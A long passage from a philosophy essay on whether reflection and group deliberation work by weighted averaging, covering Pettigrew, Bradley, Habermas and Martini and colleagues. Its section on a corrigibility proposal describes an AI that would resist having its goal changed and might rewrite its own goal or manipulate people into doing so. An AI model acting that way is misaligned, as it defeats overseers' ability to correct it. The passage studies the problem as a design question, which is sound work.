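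Pettigrew prefers the case of Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician. She practised when she could have been with friends, and worked hard at school so that she would have other skills to earn a living with. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became committed to particle physics. She now has an offer to join a band and, thanks to her schoolwork, another to study physics. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. He argues that if Roshni may count her grandmother's wishes as a reason to go, Blandine may give some weight to the past selves whose sacrifices she is benefiting from.

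Pettigrew discusses an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that Roshni's grandmother still had her wishes when she died, whereas Blandine gave hers up. He replies that if Blandine is a series of selves, none of them gave anything up, because each kept its values for as long as it existed. Someone who thinks Blandine is one person who changed her mind has no reason to accept this reply, so the argument partly relies on the view of persons that the averaging already depends on.

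The consideration Pettigrew develops most comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and beliefs. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present self, including those whose values are more like hers. This weighting resembles bounded confidence, in which members ignore opinions far from their own, although here the weight can fall gradually with distance. It also makes Aneri less likely to join the police, since she should join only if the officer she would become gets more than 2/7 of the weight.

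Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that favouring the closer self gives unsatisfactory advice. In Burri's example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but expects that in retirement he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he favours his closer self, he should sign, which seems right. But by the same reasoning Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity later, should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks that Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

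Pettigrew's theory allows this, since he never claimed that his list of considerations was complete. But then Fernanda has to judge which values are better before she can set the weights, and the averaging adds little to that judgment. Burri accepts that other formal theories of choice have the same limitation and doubts that any work in decision theory could give much more guidance.

### Comparing and predicting the selves

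Averaging Aneri's utilities makes sense only if all her selves measure them on the same scale. Like temperature scales, utility scales have an arbitrary zero and unit. If we subtract 8 from both of the police officer's utilities, making them 2 and −7, she still prefers police work by the same margin. But Aneri's average for police work can no longer exceed 3, so she should choose conservation whatever the weights.

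Pettigrew considers comparing selves' utilities by setting each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. He rejects this because a man who imagined ever more horrible tortures would raise the utility he assigned to a lemon ice cream. Aneri also cannot compare her selves' utilities by using things she seems to like as much as before, such as chocolate and vanilla ice cream, because utilities belong to whole outcomes. Once she is a police officer, she values a life in the police more highly, whichever flavour she eats.

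Pettigrew's own solution is to compare the sizes of differences. Aneri might judge that her liking for a life in the police with chocolate ice cream has changed by as much as her earlier liking for chocolate exceeded her liking for vanilla in such a life. Two such judgments fix both the zero and the unit. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make them, and someone looking back on a change of career perhaps could. But Aneri has to decide beforehand, when she can only guess what she would report as an officer.

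Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and for many people becoming a parent is one of them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that if someone can't know what being a parent will be like for her, she can't know its utility, or even guess it properly, and so can't make the decision by calculating. Pettigrew replies that such a person can treat her future utility as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose 30 per cent of parents value the experience at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. If she has no reason to think herself unusual, she can give it an expected utility of −0.8 and compare that with the expected utility of remaining childless.

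Paul answers that choosing this way is inauthentic, because the decision rests on other people's reactions instead of the person's own. Pettigrew responds that the person uses the figures only as evidence about her own reactions, which is different from copying what most people value. Sarah Moss also objects that such estimates don't amount to knowledge, because the figures might be quite different for adoptive parents, say, or for people with the same family support as her own. Pettigrew considers this standard too demanding, since by it hardly anyone facing an important decision could know even that rain was at least 50 per cent likely.

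His replies show that someone can choose rationally without knowing what her later values will be. But the average is still not an agreement between her present and future selves, because it includes only her present predictions of what she will value later.

### Averaging in order to choose

Pettigrew separates the values a person has at a given time from the values she should use to decide. Averaging produces only the second kind. Aneri values police work at 3 when she makes her decision and at 10 once she is an established officer. With equal weights, she decides as though its utility were 6.5. Averaging changes neither of her own values, so in Bradley's terms it is aggregation without deliberation.

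The theory is therefore not evidence that people's values change by averaging, and Pettigrew doesn't claim that they do, though they still could. One way to test this is to apply DeGroot's rule to a series of selves and see what kind of life results. The following calculations are not Pettigrew's, and the numbers are only for illustration.

Suppose a woman starts with a single value of 0.2 and forms each later value by averaging the values she has held so far. Every number in the average is 0.2, so she stays at 0.2 whatever the weights. If she instead held 0.2 at twenty and 0.5 at forty, and from then on takes the plain average of all the values she has held, she moves to 0.35 and stays there.

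Now suppose she has values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at ages twenty, forty and sixty, and that all three selves can keep revising their values. Each self gives weight only to itself and to earlier selves. The first gives all its weight to itself. The second gives 0.3 to the first and 0.7 to itself. The third gives 0.2 to the first, 0.3 to the second and 0.5 to itself.

| Round | Self at twenty | Self at forty | Self at sixty |
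|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.347 | 0.483 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.303 | 0.386 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.208 | 0.213 |

All three end at 0.2. The first self never moves, and the second closes 30 per cent of the gap between them in each round. The third listens to both of them, so it approaches 0.2 as well. This happens with any weights and any number of selves, as long as each later self gives some weight to an earlier one. If each self instead listens only to itself and to later selves, the last one never moves and everyone ends at 0.9. The direction of deference determines the final value, even if that value is the worst of the three.

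This version is also unrealistic, because a woman of sixty can't change what she valued at twenty. Suppose her earlier values stay fixed and only the oldest self revises, with the same weights as before. She moves from 0.9 to 0.64, then to 0.51, and eventually settles at 0.38, a weighted average of only her earlier values, 0.2 and 0.5. The value she started with at sixty doesn't affect the result, even though she gave half the weight to her current view in every round. To keep some of that value, she would need an anchor of the kind Friedkin and Johnsen describe.

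None of these versions of the rule explains how a woman who began at 0.2 came to hold 0.5 or 0.9. Averages stay within the range of their inputs, so something else must have moved her. Pettigrew's examples include many possible causes. Police work changes what Aneri values, and parents form a bond with a particular child. Brenda, an atheist on a weekend trip to the Vatican, stands in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* day after day and finds God. Giang's case is the most like an opinion model, and there the influence comes from another person, Gail, whose preferences Giang's would gradually come to match.

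Experience could still supply new values that averaging then blends with the old ones. Brenda might, for instance, drift partway back to her former views once she was home. This account is coherent, and evidence about what happens to people after a conversion could support it. But averaging would then explain only how much of the change lasts, and the direction of the change would depend on what she saw in Rome.

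### An application to AI

Goldstein's draft paper *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* proposes using Pettigrew's averaging to build AI systems that let people change the systems' goals. In the paper's example, an AI has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. If it keeps its goal of making paperclips, it will make 500 more. If it lets its designers switch its goal to making staples, it will make 500 staples and value each at 10.

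Keeping the paperclips is worth 1,000 by the AI's present goal and switching is worth 500, so an ordinary maximiser would resist the change. Switching is worth 5,000 by the AI's future goal, so an AI that gave both goals equal weight would value switching at the average, 2,750, and would accept.

The result depends heavily on the value of 10. If the new goal valued each staple at 3 or less, the AI would have no reason to prefer the switch. The designers therefore have to offer goals that are easier to score highly on, and the AI has to trust them to do so. Goldstein points out that this also gives the AI a reason to rewrite its own goal so that each paperclip counts for 10, or to manipulate people into doing it. As remedies, Goldstein proposes adapting Pettigrew's suggestion about closeness to give less weight to goals more extreme than the present one, and penalising actions that take more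 effort.

In this design too, averaging affects only whether the AI accepts the new goal. The designers write that goal, and an AI that accepts it makes staples and no longer values paperclips.

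## The view that reasoning is not averaging

Experience can lead a person to a value outside the range of those she has held so far, as it did for Brenda in front of the *Pietà*. A good argument can do the same even if she learns no new facts. If an average always falls within that range, at least some reasoning isn't averaging.

### Why averages stay in range

Let M be the highest opinion in a group at some round. A member's next opinion is a weighted average of the current opinions, and none of these exceeds M. Replacing all of them with M could only raise the result. Because her weights sum to 1, the result would then be exactly M:

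x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + … + w_in x_n(t) ≤ (w_i1 + … + w_in) M = M.

So nobody's next opinion can be higher than M or, by the same reasoning, lower than the current lowest opinion. This holds in every round, so everyone stays within the starting range.

The proof assumes only that no weight is negative and that each member's weights sum to 1, so the weights can come from anywhere and can change from round to round. *Discrete-Time Polar Opinion Dynamics with Susceptibility* (2017) proves the same limit for a model in which weights vary over time and members differ in how open they are to influence. The limit also holds under bounded confidence, because each member still takes an average, though of fewer opinions. Anchoring members to their starting opinions doesn't change the limit, because those opinions are already inside the range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026)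 describes both DeGroot's rule and Friedkin and Johnsen's as "structurally incapable" of leaving that range.

The limit is tighter when each member has opinions about several things. *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) proves that each member's later list of opinions must then be an average of the starting lists, with the same weights used for every opinion on the list. This rules out some changes even when each number stays within the range of the starting numbers. Steele (2012), in *Testimony as Evidence*, gives an example. Someone assigns probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 to three possibilities, and learns that another person assigns them 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The laws of probability allow her to end up at 1/3 for each. She would do so if she thought the other person was twice as likely to hold those opinions if the first possibility is true as if the second is, and two-thirds as likely if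 the third is true as if the second is. No average of the two lists gives this result, because to keep the second possibility at 1/3 she would have to ignore the other person completely, and then the first would stay at 1/6.

Values too can end up outside the range of the starting opinions. Suppose a woman is deciding how much an animal's pain matters compared with the same pain in an adult human, on a scale from 0 to 1. One part of her puts it at 0, because animals can't reason or take on duties. Another part puts it at 0.2. Then she thinks about newborns, who can't reason or take on duties either, yet she has always put a newborn's pain at 0.9. The newborn's future abilities don't explain the difference, because she would care just as much about the pain of a baby who was certain to die within a week. She can find no other difference that she accepts as relevant, so she raises her figure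 for animals to 0.9.

Her highest opinion about animals was 0.2, so repeated averaging could not have taken her to 0.9, whatever weights she used. She noticed that her reason for discounting pain in animals is one she rejects for babies, without learning anything new about either.

A defender of averaging might reply that 0.9, her view about babies, was in her mind all along and should count as a third input. Ye and colleagues' model, which has topics in place of people, could represent this by making her view on animals depend on her view on babies. But her view about babies has no bearing on animals until she accepts that the two cases are alike, and she accepted that because of the argument. An equal average of all three figures would also be hard to defend. It would be about 0.37, which may be too high if the difference between babies and animals justifies a discount, and is too low if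 it doesn't. She might reasonably settle on a middle figure if she were unsure whether the argument worked, but she would first have to judge how good the argument was.

### What people can learn from one another

Bradley gives a counterexample about factual reasoning. One person has seen that A is true and thinks B is 30 per cent likely, while another has seen that B is true and thinks A is 30 per cent likely. Each knows that the other has checked.

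| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Second person | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Equal average | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| What both should conclude | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the first person reports being certain of A and the second reports being certain of B, each should accept the other's report. Both then know that A and B are true. Averaging can't produce this result, because both began by giving "A and B" a probability of 0.3, and any average of 0.3 and 0.3 is 0.3. Averaging also makes them less certain of what they already knew. With equal weights, the first person's confidence in A, which she saw for herself, falls from 1 to 0.65.

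The geometric average gives the right answer in this case, because "A and B" is the only possibility that neither person has ruled out. The example is another reason to doubt irrelevance of alternatives, the condition of Wagner's theorem that the geometric average violates.

Bradley (2007), in *Taking Advantage of Difference in Opinion*, uses a similar case to argue against the principle that a group should keep any probability its members agree on. The two people agreed on 0.3, and both were right to abandon it after they listened to each other.

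The same paper gives an example about preferences, in which John and Jane both prefer restaurant X to restaurant Y. John cares only about quality and has eaten only at Y, while Jane cares only about price and has eaten only at X. When John hears that Jane likes X, he infers that it is cheap, and presumably that the food is nothing special, so he switches to Y. In Bradley's version Jane infers that Y is expensive, which would give her no reason to switch. The example works if she instead infers that John found Y mediocre and that it is therefore probably cheap. Both then prefer Y, although neither did at the start. Their values haven't changed, since John still wants good food and Jane still wants a low bill, so the example shows only that preferences between particular options can reverse when beliefs change.

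People can also have good reason to become more confident than any of them was at first. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97 per cent confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug. She asks an equally qualified colleague, who works it out independently and is 96 per cent confident of the same dose. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though her colleague has just confirmed her answer. Easwaran and colleagues call the increase that seems called for "synergy", and propose a rule that allows it. If two people give a statement probabilities p and q, each should move to

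pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

For the two doctors, the result is about 0.999. The basic rule suits people who are equally reliable and have entirely separate evidence, and Easwaran and colleagues offer it only as a shortcut. They think the correct method is Bayesian updating, in which a person treats someone else's opinion as evidence and compares how likely the other person would be to hold it if the statement were true and if it were false.

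### Counting the same evidence twice

A single round of averaging uses each person's opinion once, but further rounds use it again, as the pair who started at 0.2 and 0.8 show. She gives his opinion a weight of 0.3, so after one round his starting view makes up 30 per cent of hers. In the second round she averages in his new opinion, which is still mostly his old one, and the share rises to 45 per cent. It reaches 52.5 per cent after the third round and approaches 60 per cent as the rounds continue. He has told her nothing new, and she has no more reason to trust him than she had at the start.

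Martini and colleagues point out that the only new information in later rounds is that the others have changed their minds, which mainly shows how easily they are influenced. They also consider a more favourable reading, in which each round uses a different kind of knowledge, so nothing is counted twice. The first set of weights would reflect how much people know about the question, the second how good they are at recognising who knows about it, and so on. But people would then have to judge how good others are at recognising who can recognise expertise, and they think the model soon becomes absurd as a description of what anyone does.

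Averaging one person at a time creates a related problem, because the result depends on the order. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone with an opinion of 0.3 meets people with opinions of 0.5 and 0.8 and splits the difference each time. She ends at 0.6 if she meets them in that order and at 0.525 if she meets them in reverse. If she meets both at once and averages all three opinions, she ends at about 0.533. She could avoid these differences by keeping count of how many opinions have already gone into her own. A person reflecting alone would have to keep the same count of her own earlier thoughts, and it's doubtful that anyone does.

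Averaging also doesn't account for where opinions come from. Bradley compares two scientists who run separate experiments with two who run one experiment together. All four report that a hypothesis is highly probable. The separate reports should persuade us more, because the joint reports rest on the same data. Suppose all four started at 0.5 and now report 0.8. Easwaran and colleagues' rule would take someone who heard the two separate reports to about 0.94, whereas the joint reports justify only 0.8. Averaging with the same weights gives the same result in both cases, and that result can't exceed 0.8.

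Bradley accepts that people could choose weights with such connections in mind, and Steele develops this into a defence of averaging. The argument for constant weights doesn't require the same weights for every group and every question, so someone can use one set for scientists who worked separately and another for those who worked together. But Steele admits that it's unclear how to turn facts about a group into weights. Whoever sets the weights must first work out how the sources depend on one another, which is much of the reasoning that the average was supposed to represent.

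Laddaga's objection, which Lehrer and Wagner dismissed for horse races, also applies to some moral questions. Suppose a sceptical part of a woman gives a 0.2 chance that fish can suffer and a 0.2 chance that promises to the dead are binding. An earnest part of her gives each a 0.8 chance, and both parts regard the two questions as unrelated. As with the cheerful and gloomy moods, averaging the parts equally makes the questions related. Each claim gets a chance of 0.5, so the chance of both being true would be 0.25 if they were unrelated, but averaging gives 0.34.

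If a biologist then convinced her that fish suffer, she would become 68 per cent confident that promises to the dead are binding. If she had spoken to the biologist first and averaged afterwards, she would have been 50 per cent confident. The higher figure makes sense only if research on fish shows that her earnest side is the better judge of promises, and it's hard to see how it could.

In a similar case about coin tosses, Wagner says that one should obviously average the chances for a single toss first and then work out the combinations, treating the tosses as unrelated. That would give 0.25 here. Easwaran and colleagues agree that this is sometimes right, but they object that the averaging rule gives no way to determine when. The person has to know already which questions are unrelated.

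### The better argument

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of agreement rules out weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his ideal is an open, critical discussion, free of social and economic pressure, among people who treat one another as equals. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in such a discussion. The participants should answer yes or no only because of the "unforced force of the better argument". He distinguishes the resulting agreement from a contract, which each side may accept for its own self-interested reasons.

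In Lehrer and Wagner's model, by contrast, a person moves toward someone else's opinion because she respects their judgment. Reasons affect the outcome only if they have already changed someone's opinion or the weight someone gives to another person's opinion.

The philosopher Jane Braaten defended Habermas's procedure against Lehrer and Wagner's in 1987. For Habermas, people who can't settle a question may need to step back and discuss the terms and standards they are using to argue about it. Braaten argues that if averaging is meant to replace that stage, it fails to use all the information available, and the participants have no obligation to accept the result. The woman thinking about animal pain illustrates this. The two parts of her disagreed about a number, but the comparison with infants showed that she didn't accept the standard behind the lower number, the ability to reason. If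 she had averaged 0 and 0.2, she would never have examined that standard.

If averaging is instead meant to begin only after such discussion ends, Braaten asks why the participants should average at all. Whatever ended the discussion, such as a lack of evidence, doesn't make the midpoint more likely to be right. The participants could just as rationally leave the question open until they learn more.

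Braaten's argument is persuasive against averaging as a way to form opinions, but less so against averaging as a way to make decisions. The woman who buys pork has to cook something tonight, and she can't wait for philosophers to settle the question of animal pain. She can use a compromise figure to plan dinner without believing it, much as Aneri could choose a career using a utility that none of her selves held.

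Habermas is also hard to cite in support of the idea that reflection is a discussion inside one mind. He criticises Kant for assuming that a single person can test a moral norm by imagining herself in everyone else's position. He argues that when people's ways of life differ, each of them has to test the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world. On this view, the parts of one mind can't stand in for other people.

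### What changes inside one mind

Each of Bradley's two observers had seen something the other had not. The parts of one mind can usually draw on the same memories, so a woman who has seen both A and B doesn't need one part of her to inform another. The counterexample is therefore much weaker when applied to a single mind. It still has some force when access to memories is uneven, for instance if she remembers certain things only when she is angry, or if she finds an old diary that records something she has forgotten.

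The case of the two doctors also weakens, since agreement between two parts of a mind adds little if both rely on the same facts. But Easwaran and colleagues doubt that it's always clear what counts as having the same evidence. Their example is chicken-sexers, who, at least in philosophers' retellings, learn to tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how. If two of them look at the same chick and one is 70 per cent confident that it is male while the other is 90 per cent, they may be responding to different features of it. Likewise, a person's first impression of a stranger and her later, more careful judgment could rest on different cues. If they do, their agreement should make her more confident than either would alone, but she may have no way of knowing whether they do.

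Double counting is a more serious problem within one agent than in a group. In a group, the fact that someone has changed his mind can be informative. Bradley describes Anne, who sees Bob move toward Cara's opinion and infers that Bob, who knows Cara's record, thinks her reliable. If the parts of one agent already share all their information, a change in one part gives the others no new evidence. A man who goes over the same worry every night and becomes surer of it each time is counting the same evidence repeatedly.

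Common sources are also a bigger problem within one person than in a group. Someone might feel guilty about missing church, believe that ritual holds families together, and be moved by hymns, all because of the same upbringing. All three incline her to go back, but they're more like three reports of one experiment than reports of three separate experiments. She would find it hard to trace these connections, whereas scientists can ask one another whose data they used.

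The range limit doesn't depend on who has which evidence, so it applies to a single mind just as it applies to a group. The woman got no new evidence from the argument about infants. Steele's three-way example also applies to a single mind, because Steele considers only people who have already shared their evidence as far as they can.

Another of Bradley's objections may fit a single mind even better than a group. If someone thinks another person's judgment is biased in a known direction, she may be right to move away from that judgment when she hears it. That would require a negative weight, which the averaging model doesn't allow. Similarly, a man who knows that he envies his brother may notice a surge of disapproval at something his brother has done, and take it as a sign that he is being unfair. He might then judge his brother less harshly than he did when he was calm, so his final view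 would lie outside the range between his calm judgment and his envious one.

### What defenders can say

One reply is that a person need not keep the same weights. Martini and colleagues ask why people who still disagree wouldn't change the weights instead of averaging again. After thinking about infants, the woman could stop giving any weight to the part of her that put animal pain at 0. That would bring her to 0.2, but changing the weights could take her no further, because the range limit holds whatever the weights are.

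A formula of Bradley's makes the difficulty easy to see. If someone's opinion changes after she considers one other opinion, the weight she must have given it is

w = (new opinion − old opinion) / (other opinion − old opinion).

If the part that began at 0 moved, its weight on the other part's opinion would have to be 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the part that began at 0.2 moved, its weight would have to be −3.5. Neither is possible in an averaging model. So researchers could in principle test whether people average by measuring their opinions before and after they reflect, and checking whether the implied weights lie between 0 and 1.

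The reply works better when a person ends up somewhere between their starting views, like the man who stopped counting his disgust at an unfamiliar food, because some set of weights will always fit. But anyone who defends averaging this way accepts that the man's reasoning set the weights and that the average only records the result. And a model that allows any change of weights after the fact can predict only that he will end up somewhere within the range of his starting views.

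Critics of averaging can also overstate their case. Steele shows that any single act of averaging matches what some possible Bayesian reasoner would do, so averaging once need not be irrational. In *Learning from others*, Bradley (2017) argued that when someone ought to defer, fully or partly, to another person's opinion, averaging agrees with Bayesian updating only in trivial cases. Others have since found a mathematical error that invalidates the paper's main result. The original counterexample doesn't depend on that result, and anyone can check it by hand, but it shows only that averaging is sometimes wrong.

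The other reply is that averaging was meant only for the disagreement that remains after people have finished reasoning. Lehrer and Wagner begin with people who still disagree "after thorough discussion". The method in *Rationality as weighted averaging* also covers information that a person can't state as evidence. The doctor who doubted her diagnosis when she looked at the patient might be unable to say why, and her doubt could then be given a weight even though it couldn't be put into an argument.

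Bradley answers that a group never quite finishes reasoning. Once the members announce their final opinions, each learns what the others think after hearing all the arguments, and this may be a reason to reconsider. This answer is weaker for one person, who already knows most of her own opinions, though she may be surprised by how strongly she holds one when she tries to put a number on it.

This second reply is more convincing than the first, but it requires a larger concession. Suppose the woman who now puts a pig's pain at 0.9 then thinks about fish. She reads what she can about their nervous systems and runs out of arguments, with one part of her still putting a fish's pain at 0.3 and another at 0.6. She might sensibly use 0.45 when she decides what to buy. Averaging would then describe how she dealt with a disagreement that her reasons couldn't settle, but not how she came to put a pig's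 pain at 0.9, which was by far the larger change in her values.

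## The view that averaging suits values but not facts

Counting the same evidence twice is a mistake only if the question has a right answer. A question about a firm's future sales has one, but there may be none when friends are choosing between a restaurant, a film and a concert. Martini and colleagues' objections to averaging all concern factual disputes, including a further one, that people's reputation for expertise usually doesn't match how well they perform. They think the model does much better with choices like the friends', and they defend repeated averaging for disputes about preferences, tastes and ethical values.

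Martini and colleagues want to defend averaging as a way to reach consensus, and not only as a method of choosing. They distinguish compromise from consensus, in which each person adopts the result as her own view, much as Bradley distinguishes aggregation from deliberation. By this distinction, Aneri's averaged utility was a compromise. For averaging to produce a consensus, people need a reason to change what they prefer, and Martini and colleagues look for that reason in the meaning of the weights.

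### Similarity and concern

A weight could measure similarity of values, so that each friend gives most weight to whoever's values best match her own. Martini and colleagues consider this reading coherent but barely develop it. It resembles bounded confidence and, oddly, has people listen most to those who give them the least reason to change their minds. It also doesn't explain why someone should move toward another person's preference.

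Martini and colleagues prefer to treat the weight a person gives someone else as a degree of concern for her. People taking a visiting speaker to dinner can reasonably give her extra say in the plans, whatever they think of her taste. Being related to someone is a good reason to care what she wants to eat, but a poor reason to trust her sales forecast. A person can therefore give a lot of weight to someone whose preferences are nothing like her own. Martini and colleagues also count the wish to fit in as a reason to give weight, as when a Merlot drinker wants to share her friends' taste for Pinot Noir.

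If a weight is the share of one person's preference that depends on another's, the weighted average follows from what the weights mean. Martini and colleagues admit that they stipulate this meaning, and the case for averaging depends a good deal on it. Suppose a woman's preference about dinner is 0.2, on a scale from 0 for a Dutch restaurant to 1 for a Thai one. Her friend's is 0.9, and she cares equally about both preferences. If her discomfort grows with the square of the distance from each preference, she will be most comfortable at the average, 0.55. If it grows in proportion to the distance, every point from 0.2 to 0.9 suits her equally well. So concern for her friend's preference leads to ordinary averaging only on some assumptions about how her discomfort grows with disagreement.

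### Why friends would keep averaging

After one round of averaging about a fact, people have already used what they know about one another's opinions, but a wish to agree lasts as long as the disagreement does. Friends who have moved closer but still want different restaurants have the same reason to move closer again. Martini and colleagues think agreement can be a joint goal that matters more to the friends than their remaining differences, as it might for a committee that has to be unanimous.

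In their example, a friend goes on asking for Thai food after the woman has given both preferences equal weight. Suppose the friend gives 0.9 of the weight to her own preference. After one round the woman is at 0.55 and the friend at 0.83, after two they are at 0.69 and about 0.80, and they eventually agree at about 0.78. The friend's original preference has five-sixths of the weight in that result, although the woman meant to give it only half.

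In a factual dispute this would be hard to justify unless the friend were far more competent. Martini and colleagues argue that here the woman has learned that her friend's preference is stronger than hers. The friend may be a vegetarian, may love Thai food but rarely get it, or may have had a terrible evening at the Dutch place. Repeated averaging reflects how strong a preference is without anyone having to state its strength.

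A friend might also refuse to budge because she doesn't care what anyone else wants. Martini and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because a vegan with a very strong preference behaves the same way as one who won't make the slightest concession, and her friends accommodate her because she is their friend. This seems too hasty, since her friends can tell the difference by asking her why or noticing whether she ever gives way about films. Martini and colleagues also restrict their argument to cases that don't conflict with anyone's fundamental personal values. That is a serious limitation for a theory of reflection, since those are often the values a person reflects on.

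Concern for a friend and a wish to agree with her also have different effects. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) gives a simple model of concern, in which each person's final utility is

u_i = f_i + the sum of a_ij u_j over everyone else.

Here f_i is what she gets from the outcome for herself, and a_ij is how much person j's final utility matters to her. When these equations have a solution, each person's final utility is a linear combination of all the f's. *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Larson, 2019) likewise finds that choosing for people who care about their neighbours' satisfaction becomes a weighted form of ordinary preference aggregation. Both results are consistent with the idea that concern for others combines preferences linearly.

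But each person's own taste stays in the equations. If the woman and her friend each give half the weight to their own taste and half to the other's final utility, they end at about 0.43 and 0.67. This is Friedkin and Johnsen's rule with an anchor of 0.5. Two people can therefore care a great deal about each other and still want different dinners. To agree, they must also wish to want the same thing, and Martini and colleagues' defence of repetition depends on that wish.

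### From friends to one mind

When the woman gives way to her friend, someone else enjoys the meal. If one part of her gives way to another, she is the one who eats either way, so it isn't obvious whom the concern is for. Feldman and Hazlett's *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* sets out one possible answer from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt before criticising his wider view. Frankfurt holds that people identify with some of their desires, meaning that they approve of them, want to keep them and want to act on them. A person could care about her desires in this way to different degrees, and those degrees could serve as weights.

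These would be her attitudes to her desires, not her desires' attitudes to one another, so they supply a single row of weights, one for each desire, instead of a table. She could use them once to reach a decision, but they give no reason for her love of bacon to move toward her concern for pigs. Caring about one another makes more sense for a person's selves at different times than for her desires. A woman of forty can care about how she will live at sixty much as she cares about a friend, and her older self will be there to benefit. Her older self can care about her too, but can no longer do anything for her.

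A wish for inner harmony might take the place of the wish to agree. Frankfurt thinks people have good reason to want it. *In Defense of Ambivalence*, a draft by Feldman and Hazlett, quotes his description of ambivalence as "a disease of the will", for which the cure is wholeheartedness. But Frankfurt's wholehearted person takes a side in the conflict instead of looking for a point in between. She may also keep the other desire. A reluctant smoker who sides firmly with her wish to stop is wholehearted even though she still wants a cigarette.

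Wanting harmony also gives a person no reason to prefer one outcome to another. The friends want to agree partly because they want to please each other, so an outcome that ignores one of them is worse. Someone who only wants peace of mind would be as content at 0.2 or 0.9 as at 0.55, and might get it fastest by eliminating the weaker desire.

The stubborn friend is the hardest part of the analogy to apply to a single person. Feldman and Hazlett describe a recovering addict who wants to take drugs but judges that it would be best not to. Suppose his craving stays fixed at 1, while the rest of him starts at 0 and gives the craving a weight of 0.05. Repeated averaging eventually brings the rest of him to 1 as well. The craving determines the result because it never changes, and that is a large part of what is wrong with it.

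Some stubborn desires do deserve more influence. A man who has tried for years to stop wanting a child, and can't, has probably found out something about how much it matters to him. The averaging rule treats him and the addict alike, because both have a desire that won't change. Martini and colleagues could exclude the addict by appealing to his fundamental values, but the addict would have to work out which of his values are fundamental before averaging.

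### If values can be mistaken

All of this assumes that no fact settles what to value. Cognitivists who believe in moral truths reject that assumption for morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, cognitivists hold that moral statements express beliefs and can be true or false, while non-cognitivists hold that they typically express attitudes more like desire or approval. Martini and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, and in a note they invite cognitivists to substitute whatever examples they consider non-factual.

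For a cognitivist who thinks there is a truth about how much a pig's pain matters, the defence then covers wine and restaurants but not pigs. One part of the woman put animal pain at 0. Being considerate toward that part would have no bearing on whether 0 is correct, just as being fond of an uncle has no bearing on whether his weather forecasts are accurate. The objections about double counting, shared sources and the range of the inputs then apply to her values as they do to facts. *Right decisions or happy decision‐makers?* similarly distinguishes a group's right decision, which might please nobody, from a popular one, which might be wrong. It still recommends Lehrer and Wagner's model in a large range of settings.

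Non-cognitivism doesn't automatically rule out error either. Simon Blackburn, who thinks moral judgments express attitudes, says he can still worry that some of his own come from a lack of information, imagination, maturity or coherence. In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester (2021) develops this into a theory. A person improves her outlook step by step, using the standards she accepts at each step, and those standards may change too. Roughly, a judgment she holds now is mistaken if, whatever improvements she makes, she could still go on to reach a point where she accepts the opposite judgment and no further improvement would change her mind.

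Critics doubt that this allows for enough error. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, objects that on Blackburn's view other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but I can't. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, imagines Ava, who believes that eating meat is wrong. She can sensibly think that her view might survive every improvement and still be mistaken. Beddor proposes that she is expressing uncertainty, which he explains through degrees of planning to have reactions such as blame. On any of these accounts, a person who doubts one of her values has a reason to examine it. If she averages it with her other views instead, she may preserve part of the defect.

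Gamester's theory leaves some room for averaging. From the same starting outlook, one series of improvements might lead someone to accept a judgment permanently, and another might lead them to reject it permanently. Gamester treats such a question as having no determinate answer and suggests that the person might as well flip a coin. If they chose a middle course instead, they wouldn't be overlooking a better answer.

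If a value is only a preference and can't be mistaken in any of these ways, averaging is permissible, and people who care about one another may have good reason to do it. But averaging still leaves out their reasons for their preferences. The woman who compared animals with infants would have noticed her inconsistency whether or not there are moral facts. Preferences also often rest on factual beliefs, as John's and Jane's choices of restaurant did. Martini and colleagues recognise this in academic hiring, where a committee may disagree both about how good the candidates are and about which fields are worth having. They recommend separating the two kinds of disagreement but admit that this is usually hard.

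### Leaving a conflict alone

Treating values as preferences creates a new difficulty, because a single number can't distinguish someone who is torn from someone who is indifferent. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who was torn during the Second World War between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who had lost her other son. On a single scale from wanting to stay to wanting to go, he would score near the middle, as would someone who didn't care either way. For this reason the psychologist K. J. Kaplan proposed in 1972 that researchers measure the positive and negative sides of an attitude separately.

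Averaging on Kaplan's two scales can make the parts of a person agree while leaving each part conflicted. Suppose one part of a woman wants a child at 0.9 and wants not to have one at 0.1, and another part has the figures reversed. If they average equally, both parts end at 0.5 on each scale. They agree exactly, but each wants a child as much as it wants not to have one. On a single scale, the same result would look like the end of the conflict.

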